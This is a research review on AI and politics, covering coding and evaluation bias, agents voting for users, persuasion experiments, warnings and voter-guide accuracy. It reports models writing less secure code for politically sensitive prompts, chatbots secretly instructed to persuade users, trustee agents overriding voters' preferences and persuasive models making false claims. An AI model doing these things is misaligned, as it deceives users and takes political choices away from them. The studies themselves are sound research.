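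DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when the prompt specified that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt had no such detail. It also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the program before refusing.

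The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. CrowdStrike sent each task five times, so 27.2% is 68 of 250 programs, and it tested 121 combinations of phrases, enough for a few large differences to appear by chance. The broader pattern is more convincing, since CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for several topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, including the Uyghurs and Falun Gong. A model scored the code, and in a check against a human expert, it identified vulnerable programs correctly 91% of the time.

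CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow the government's line may have taught the model negative associations with these words, which then affected unrelated tasks. This explanation is a guess, and the company sells protection against this kind of risk. The finding also covers only one model, which is nearly two years old.

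Information about the user's identity seems to affect code security less. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the user's demographic description and found no systematic pattern in the security flaws in two models' code, although other measures of code quality did vary. The descriptions weren't political, so the study doesn't rule out an effect like the one in DeepSeek-R1.

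### Does the author's name change the assessment?

People also use agents to judge text, for example to rank comments on a proposed law or pick the strongest submissions to an inquiry. Chen and colleagues tested models on parliamentary motions and found that a party's name can change a model's vote on an identical text. Naming an author can also change how a model rates an argument.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 disputed topics. Each model rated each statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with different authors named, for a total of 192,000 ratings. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%, whichever model had written the statements. Agreement fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the statements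 to "a person from China".

The drop was largest in DeepSeek's own model, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. DeepSeek scored one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

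Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, proposes a narrower explanation, that models mark an argument down when it doesn't fit what they expect from its author. Loi tested this with newer models by attributing opposing arguments to groups with opposing politics, with each rating in a separate request. In the result that Loi puts first, GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of two arguments about AI policy from 0 to 1:

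| Named author | National-security argument | Civil-rights argument |
|---|---|---|
| CODEPINK (left-wing anti-war group) | 0.359 | 0.742 |
| College Republicans | 0.639 | 0.721 |

With GPT-6 Sol, Republicans led by 0.280 on the national security argument and trailed by 0.021 on the civil rights argument. The difference between these gaps, 0.301, shows that the effect of the author depended on the argument, since a general preference for Republicans would have given them a similar advantage on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 also showed such effects in German and Swiss comparisons, while GPT-4o showed almost none.

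Loi's test can't show whether CODEPINK was penalised or College Republicans were rewarded, because every version of the text named an author. A mismatch between the author and the position in the text can't explain every result, because Sonnet 4.5 also treated two right-leaning German groups differently, even though both would be expected to take the same position on government debt.

Knowing who wrote an argument can sometimes help in judging it. When a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, it may annoy its own donors, and its willingness to do so is some evidence that it finds the case strong. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned this way, raising its rating of an argument for looser German borrowing limits from 0.65 to 0.75 when the named author was a politician known for opposing them. Loi objects to mixing questions that should be answered separately: whether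 CODEPINK really wrote a text, whether it is a reliable source and whether the argument is sound.

A label that changes an agent's rating of a piece of work may not change what the agent does next. Models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) scored identical work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labeled as their own. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found a smaller effect, about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, but the models still corrected every wrong answer regardless of the label. The wrong answers may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Contested political arguments often have no correct answer to counteract the label's influence.

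### Do agents discriminate by party?

An agent that screens job applicants might treat "volunteer, College Republicans" on a résumé differently from "volunteer, College Democrats". Few studies test this, and most work on discrimination by agents concerns race, gender or disability. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) summarises an early exception, a 2023 experiment in which Veldanda and colleagues asked versions of Claude, Bard and GPT whether applicants suited a job category and found limited bias across political views.

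That result may not apply to current models, because political bias could reverse within a few years, as racial bias did in one hiring study. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent pairs of résumés to 14 models and asked whether to advance each applicant to a phone interview. The one model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, much as human employers do in field experiments, but the bias reversed in later generations.

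The closest recent test of whether models discriminate by opinion concerns attitudes to AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), models compared résumés from equally qualified applicants who wrote about AI differently. The models generally preferred applicants who weren't sceptical of AI, although differences in qualifications mattered more. An irrelevant opinion can therefore influence a screening decision, but this result doesn't show partisan bias, because both parties include people who are sceptical of AI.

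A good test of partisan bias would also need to let the agent act. *AgentFairBench* (2026) does this for demographic traits, recording both the agent's decision and what further information it requests beforehand. A test that recorded only decisions would miss an agent that invited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans to interview but checked the references of only one group. Karvonen and Marks, cited in *AgentFairBench*, found that telling models to avoid bias reduced hiring disparities in bare test prompts but not in prompts with realistic detail.

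### Agents that vote for a person

Some agents make political decisions on someone's behalf. JPMorgan is reportedly using an AI system to replace the firms that advise it on shareholder votes for $7 trillion of clients' assets. Hall describes building two such advisers in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*.

The first agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and a description of Hall's views on corporate governance. When Hall asked it about a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems, it recommended voting no for the reasons Hall would have given. The second agent imitated ISS, a large firm that advises shareholders, and agreed with its recommendations on over 90% of 35 real proposals. Small changes to the instructions, such as emphasising "stakeholder accountability" instead of "long-term shareholder value", noticeably changed the rate of agreement,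 so whoever writes the instructions can introduce a political leaning even if the model has none. Misleading text inside a proposal could also reverse a recommendation.

Hall wanted a like-minded adviser, but political theorists distinguish a **delegate**, who votes as constituents would, from a **trustee**, who votes for what the trustee judges to be in their interests. The politician Edmund Burke defended trustees in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment."

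In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025) tested models as delegates and as trustees. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters with detailed biographies. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a proposal. As a trustee, it scored how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve that voter in the short and long term, then chose the option with the higher weighted total.

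Suppose a model gives a "yes" vote on a carbon tax a score of 30 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and gives a "no" vote 60 and 50. If the long term gets 80% of the weight, "yes" totals 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 62 and "no" totals 52, so the trustee votes yes. If the long term gets 20%, "yes" totals 38 and "no" totals 58, so the trustee votes no. The voter controls neither the scores, which come from the model, nor the weights, which the developer sets.

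The table gives the percentage of voters for whom each model chose "yes", first as a delegate and then as a trustee.

| Proposal | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase immigration | 59 → 77 | 46 → 92 | 66 → 98 | 64 → 100 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 36 → 28 | 67 → 98 | 65 → 95 | 68 → 99 |
| Regulate abortion more strictly | 52 → 68 | 66 → 71 | 51 → 66 | 59 → 52 |
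| Allow genetically modified food | 87 → 96 | 77 → 100 | 96 → 100 | 53 → 100 |
| Raise tariffs on most imports | 63 → 99 | 57 → 91 | 60 → 56 | 64 → 3 |

On contested questions such as immigration, the trustees mostly moved towards the model's own stated position, which was usually liberal. The change was greatest for Republican and lower-income voters. GPT-4o mini judged more immigration to be in the interests of virtually all 100 voters, despite their very different lives, which suggests that the biographies barely affected its judgement. On abortion, however, three of the four models moved to the right, becoming more supportive of stricter rules.

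Trustees were more useful on questions where experts largely agree, such as the safety of genetically modified food. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees bring votes on these questions closer to expert opinion. Tariffs were an exception. The study treats the benefits of free trade as a matter of expert consensus, but both Claude models shifted strongly towards supporting tariffs when acting as trustees.

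The voters were invented, so nobody could check whether a delegate had represented them correctly or a trustee had judged their interests well. The models are also old. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) has a better design for testing whether an agent represents people correctly. Real participants discuss a policy themselves and also have an agent represent them, then report whether the agent said things they wouldn't say.

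Agents reflect their owners' politics only faintly when nobody has asked them to represent those views. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared people's tweets with their agents' posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Across 10,659 pairs, the correlation between the person's ideology and the agent's was only 0.06. It was 0.68 in the 29 pairs where both had expressed clear political positions, but such a small and unusual group is weak evidence about agents in general.

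The argument for a delegate is that people are entitled to make their own political choices, including unwise ones. But voters often lack time to study a proposal, and may want a trustee to choose what they would choose if they were better informed. Burke's voters could see how he voted, and he gave up the Bristol seat in 1780 when he expected to lose it. But a person whose agent handles dozens of ballot measures or shareholder votes may never check how it voted. An agent could avoid part of the dilemma by telling the voter where experts disagree with them and then voting as instructed. Fulay and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

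## Does talking with a slanted AI change people's views?

An AI that openly argues for one side can move people's political views by several points on a 100-point scale within minutes, though most of the effect fades over the following months. Political remarks slipped into everyday chats change views far less. In the most realistic experiment so far, eight weeks of such remarks moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while a single conversation devoted to the subject moved it by 21. None of the experiments in this section measured the mild slants that audits find in the everyday answers of current AIs, so we can only estimate their effect.

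### AI told to persuade

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate a candidate or policy from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the candidate or policy again. Researchers usually compare these ratings with those of people who chatted about something unrelated. The reported effect is an average, not the share of people who switched sides, so a 10-point effect may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

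Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues ran such experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by about 10 points. The American effect may have been smaller because few voters in 2024 were still undecided about Donald Trump.

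The conversations lasted roughly six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, and they changed feelings more often than votes. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in 25 respondents in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, changed their voting intention. After a month, about a third of the American effect remained. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so knowing this was not enough to prevent the effect.

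Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes these conversations persuasive. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Opinion moved by 8.3 points when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when they told them to supply facts and evidence. Appeals to the person's moral values were less persuasive than the basic instruction, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average.

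Each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, but the claims became less reliable as the models made more of them. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. Rand told Science News that a model that needs a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones. In all three countries where Lin and colleagues ran experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

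A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. That is a substantial share for a conversation of about nine minutes, but the follow-up covered only one model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of ordinary members of the public, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best in each expert group could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far AI and each human group moved people's agreement with a political position, compared with an unrelated chat.

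| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to similar speeds and lengths, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05).

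When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In a separate test, people could donate from a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers, but neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. So the changes are more than polite survey answers, but one conversation rarely has a large lasting effect.

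### AI that leans without trying to persuade

Ordinary chatbots don't usually have instructions to win an argument. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, came closer to normal use. It involved 935 registered American voters, 695 of whom exchanged five rounds of messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about the policies of the presidential candidates Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The researchers didn't ask the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden in what they wrote.

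Each participant divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Among people who had started at 50–50, it rose to 54.2, and among his existing supporters it stayed at 93.1. Talking to a model raised Biden's average by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model, compared with a control group of 240 people who wrote down their own political thoughts.

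In the study's better-known result, Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. The change looks larger because only an exact 50–50 split counted as undecided, so someone who moved from 50 to 51 was counted as a Biden voter.

The control group didn't talk to any AI, so the experiment can't show whether the shift came from the models' lean, the information in their answers or something else about the conversation. The results for Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, suggest that a lean can make a model more persuasive to some people and less persuasive to others. It moved undecided people the most, to 57, but moved Trump's supporters by less than a point. Some Trump supporters complained about the models' obvious bias, and a few became more committed to Trump. The researchers measured views only straight after the conversation, and all three models are now old.

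Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, isolated the effect of slant better by including a neutral chatbot. They secretly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, created by adding hidden instructions to each message. Participants first used their chatbot to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Then they played a city's mayor and divided a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

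The biased models changed the budgets of people from the opposing party. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. All of these changes differed significantly from those with the neutral model. In the budget task, the models mainly emphasised different considerations, such as security or fairness, and did not rely on unusual persuasion techniques. In the first task, most participants opened with a plain question such as "What is covenant marriage?", much as they would use a search engine.

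This is good evidence that slant can affect decisions even when the user wants information or advice. But the models' instructions made them far more partisan than most commercial chatbots. The researchers also chose the obscure subjects because few people would already have firm opinions about them, and they didn't check whether the effects lasted.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) reports a similar result from a randomised experiment. Voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the position the researchers had measured for that model. The researchers found no sign that people who knew more about AI or followed politics more closely were less affected.

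### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers set up a political conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose chatbot and let people use it for their own tasks. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks in August and September 2026.

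The first group used an unmodified assistant. The second used one with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third group used the unmodified assistant and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, but participants chose the topics.

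Velez and colleagues expected basic income to be an easy subject for covert persuasion. Few people have firm views on it, and it relates to everyday questions about jobs and money. Yet after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the assistant mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw basic income mentioned.

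Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. To illustrate these effects, the researchers treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a "yes" vote in a hypothetical ballot. The covert arguments changed the result by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

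The covert result is small enough that chance could explain part or all of it. The 95% confidence interval for the imaginary ballot runs from a 1.6-point shift away from the intended direction to a 3.7-point shift toward it. The effect on attitudes was only just statistically significant, and the weekly surveys showed no sign of it building up. The gap between the two treatments is much more certain, since the interval for the open conversation runs from 17 to 25 points.

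### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

These results don't contradict the earlier experiments. The researchers assigned participants to the groups at random, and the open conversation persuaded people about as well as such conversations usually do, so the participants who barely responded to covert remarks would probably have responded to an open argument. The covert remarks and the open conversation differed in several ways that matter for persuasion.

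People were exposed to much less discussion of basic income than in the open chat. The sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212. People whose assistant was told to argue for basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those whose assistant was told to argue against it had 1.8.

Many participants received no argument, but that accounts for only part of the gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of participants who received at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those participants, their average shift must have been about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations, which is less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Receiving more arguments didn't seem to increase the shift either. The third of participants with the most natural openings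 received more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views changed no more.

Relevance and effort may explain more. Someone who asks for help with a household budget can skip a sentence about basic income, while someone discussing basic income has to read the argument and reply to it. An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. The researchers gave the chatbot similar hidden instructions to present social media positively, but paid participants to discuss social media with it. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as in the main experiment, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work reasonably well when the user is already discussing the subject, although views on social media may also be easier to change.

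The two chatbots also had different instructions. The one in the survey was told to change the person's mind, while the covert assistant had to avoid suspicion and raise basic income at most once in a relevant session. When it argued against the policy, it often described the benefits first. A more forceful assistant might have persuaded more people, but participants already rated this one slightly more biased than the control group rated the ordinary assistant, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

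The covert remarks probably had a smaller measured effect than the open conversation partly because their effect had more time to fade. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave the AI an opening to raise the subject within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of actually receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and these users may differ from the rest.

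### What this means for ordinary answers

Current chatbots' everyday slants are usually much milder than the biases in these experiments. The Algorithms+Elections Project, for example, found that memory in real ChatGPT accounts moved answers only slightly, and towards the user's own party. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot had only a slight effect when it argued for a candidate the user already preferred, and Biden's supporters in Potter and colleagues' experiment didn't become measurably more supportive of him. Personalised slant is therefore more likely to reinforce a voter's choice than to reverse it.

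A lean that stays the same for every user, such as GPT-5.5's mild lean to the left, is more likely to change minds. It also has an advantage over Velez and colleagues' covert remarks because it appears when the user has asked about politics and wants to read the answer. Potter and colleagues' shift of 1.5 to 2.3 points is probably larger than the effect of one such conversation on a choice between two famous candidates, since their models leaned openly and participants had to keep talking for five rounds. The figure is a worse guide to a race for county commissioner, because a voter who has never heard of either candidate has no opinion to defend, much like Fisher and colleagues' participants reading about covenant marriage.

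An effect measured in a laboratory shouldn't simply be multiplied by a chatbot's number of users, because many users may never ask about the topic and the effect may fade. Suppose a chatbot has a million users in a state, and a one-sided answer about a ballot measure changes the vote of 5% of the people who read it. That would be 50,000 votes if every user read the answer and the full effect lasted until election day. But if only 5% of users ask about the measure and a third of the effect lasts, the answer changes about 830 votes (1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 1/3).

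Even 830 could be too high. People who ask a chatbot about politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. Many already agree with the answer, whereas the experiments often have the AI argue against each participant's view. Voters also hear from campaigns, friends and other chatbots. When Convovo forced GPT and Grok to choose between candidates, they mostly favoured opposite parties, so some of their influence could cancel out.

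Political conversations are also rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. On Velez and colleagues' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

Some risk remains, because an election can turn on a few hundred votes and one company's lean affects all of its users in the same direction, unlike the separate opinions of their neighbours. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, and they acknowledge that training a model to be more persuasive or giving it biased sources might have a larger effect. Biased sources matter more for agents that search the web, because a user who checks the links may find that they support the answer. The experiment also didn't test agents that make decisions for people. An agent that votes a user's shares,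 for example, can affect the result of the vote without changing anyone's mind.

### Does warning people about bias protect them?

Knowing that a chatbot may be biased can make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4.1, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view and was instructed not to invent evidence.

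Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

- **No warning.** Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.
- **A general note** that AI can have biases despite its developers' efforts. This had no detectable effect on persuasion.
- **A warning that the training data favoured the other party.** Agreement fell by 0.93 points, so persuasion was 23% weaker.
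- **A stronger partisan warning**, which added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo with a politician from the other party. Agreement fell by 0.86 points, so persuasion was 28% weaker (95% confidence interval 16–40%).

The share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken belief fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the stronger warning. In the transcripts, warned participants wrote and argued more, which suggests that they didn't simply stop listening.

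DiGiuseppe and Robison's result seems to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' finding that participants who noticed their model's bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, but it is the stronger evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose at random who was warned, whereas Fisher and colleagues couldn't choose at random who noticed the bias, and their groups were small. The timing also differed. A warning beforehand gives people a reason to question each claim as they read it, but Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only after the conversation, when a participant might already have accepted the arguments.

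A general warning can also work if it describes an intention to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They told some participants that AI models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The models then argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political issues. Warnings cut the change in participants' views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37–60%). Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

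The wording may explain why this general warning worked and DiGiuseppe and Robison's didn't. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning described a flaw that developers were trying to fix, which gives readers less reason to resist the AI than the possibility of deliberate manipulation does. The topics also differed, as Orchinik and Rand mostly used disputes with reasonable arguments on both sides, while DiGiuseppe and Robison had the AI correct beliefs that most economists think are wrong.

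The protection doesn't seem to depend on whether the warning gives a fair picture of the model. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that ChatGPT's training data leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, although both groups talked to the same model. The stronger warnings added true facts about Altman. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and Democrats read that he had donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Most tests find that ChatGPT leans left, but warning Democrats that it leaned right worked no worse than warning Republicans that it leaned left.

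In this experiment, the partisan warnings made people more resistant to a truthful correction, so anyone who wants to discredit an accurate answer can use the same method. Those who saw the warnings were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. By contrast, Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether people became better at rejecting false claims while still accepting true ones.

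The warnings in both experiments were part of the survey, not statements from a politician, a journalist or an AI company, so neither experiment shows how much the messenger matters. Older research on persuasion suggests that people would give more weight to a warning from someone they trust. Trump has called AI "woke", but that accusation might have little effect on Democrats, or even make them trust ChatGPT more. Among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Elon Musk, who has complained about left-wing bias, has a conflict of interest because his company sells a competing chatbot.

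To separate these influences, researchers could randomly vary the model's actual slant, what the warning says about it and who gives the warning. They would also need to follow people over more than one conversation, because people who argue with a chatbot after first seeing a warning may stop noticing the warning within days.

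## Does relying on AI improve political understanding?

People who research a national political issue with a chatbot seem to learn roughly as many facts as people who use a search engine. Chatbots are much less reliable on local facts, such as which congressional district an address is in. Few studies have tested whether users also understand the arguments on each side better. The effect on society is harder to predict, because a source can make every individual better informed and still make the group's decisions worse.

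### Chatbots compared with search engines

A conversation can change people's opinions without teaching them anything. To measure learning, researchers need to check whether people get better at telling true statements from false ones.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with search engines in a study of 1,147 British residents. Participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Afterwards they rated all the statements again, so the two topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

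Research with AI or search raised belief in true statements relative to belief in false ones by an average of 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The gain was 0.02 larger with AI than with search, but the interval for this difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences within ±0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends well beyond that on both sides. The true difference could be as large as a third of the average gain in favour of search, or half of it in favour of AI. The study therefore does not show that AI and search are equally effective, although it found no difference between them.

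Participants also agreed more with progressive statements about a topic after researching it, by about the same amount whether they had used a chatbot or search. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the search users.

In another experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues secretly instructed GPT-4o to persuade some users and flatter others. Neither instruction detectably changed how much people learned. This is surprising, given how well AI persuades when told to. The persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random, so it may have pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it, and these effects could have cancelled out in the average.

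In two American experiments reported in Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning*, people who used ChatGPT to research crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher found a clearer advantage for AI when they gave Californian voters BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures. Its users answered in-depth questions better than people who had an ordinary digital version of the guide, and they were less overconfident. BallotBot may have done well because it had one reliable source, which a chatbot searching the open web doesn't have.

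Other evidence is self-reported. Voters who had used AI to research candidates told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it let them vote with more confidence. One of them, Robert Siebelink, had turned to Claude because 61 people were running for governor of California. But feeling better informed is poor evidence of being better informed. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a voting-advice chatbot mostly agreed that they had gained understanding, and those who already liked AI reported larger gains. Those users may have learned more, or they may have rated the chatbot generously.

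### Voter guides with the wrong candidates

In October 2026, the Washington Post asked six popular chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county. Schaul and Duncan (2026) report in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that 48% of the more than 3,000 guides didn't say which congressional district the address was in. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one, which would have sent voters to study candidates they couldn't vote for. Only about 41% of all the guides named the right district.

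ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes about districts, but mainly because they usually didn't name one. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than a fifth of addresses. Some guides included made-up contests. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026, and Claude presented candidates for Wyoming's state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction as opponents in a US Senate race.

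Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors to websites that seemed to be AI-generated. One, a small site about voting in Georgia, had put Burke County in the wrong district, and ChatGPT repeated the mistake. The site's owner was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it: "I'm just a guy with a laptop." The chatbots usually advised users to check official sources, but often only after a long and partly wrong answer.

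Other tests produced very different error rates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026) notes that the same study's error rate across all questions was 5.1%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The tests used different questions in different months, so these figures don't show whether chatbots were getting better or worse.

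The errors don't contradict the British experiment. Think tanks and newspapers often write about immigration, and a model can learn the main facts from thousands of documents. Very few documents cover the ballot in Burke County, so one mistaken website can lead a model to the wrong answer. The Post also had no comparison group. Some people who look up their district themselves will get it wrong too, and nobody has measured how often.

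### Errors that remain when the evidence is supplied

A chatbot with web search can give a wrong answer because the search returned a bad page or because the model misreported a good one. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) isolated the model's errors by supplying the evidence themselves. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash party positions from the voting guides for the 2025 German and Dutch elections, then asked where each party stood on an issue. Three judge models checked whether each answer reported the evidence faithfully, avoided praising or criticising the party, and expressed the right degree of certainty.

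| Evidence the model received | Average score, German election |
|---|---|
| A clear statement of the party's position | 97% |
| The same statement among four irrelevant passages | within 1 point of 97% |
| An opposing party's position under this party's name | within 1 point of 97% |
| No relevant passage | 86% |
| A vague statement | 85% |
| Two passages that contradict each other | 80% |

The models mostly failed by sounding too certain. If a passage says only that a party "will examine" raising the retirement age, for example, a careful answer would explain that this doesn't settle the party's position. With vague passages like this, the models made the limits of the evidence clear only 61% of the time. When two passages conflicted, GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever came first, but only in the German test.

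When given no relevant passage, GPT always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged the gap but often answered from their training data anyway, and these answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Peters and colleagues count answering this way as a failure, which is debatable because many users would prefer a usually correct answer with a warning. But the models' training data ended close to the elections, so it was unusually current. If a party later changed its policy, the model would still describe the old one.

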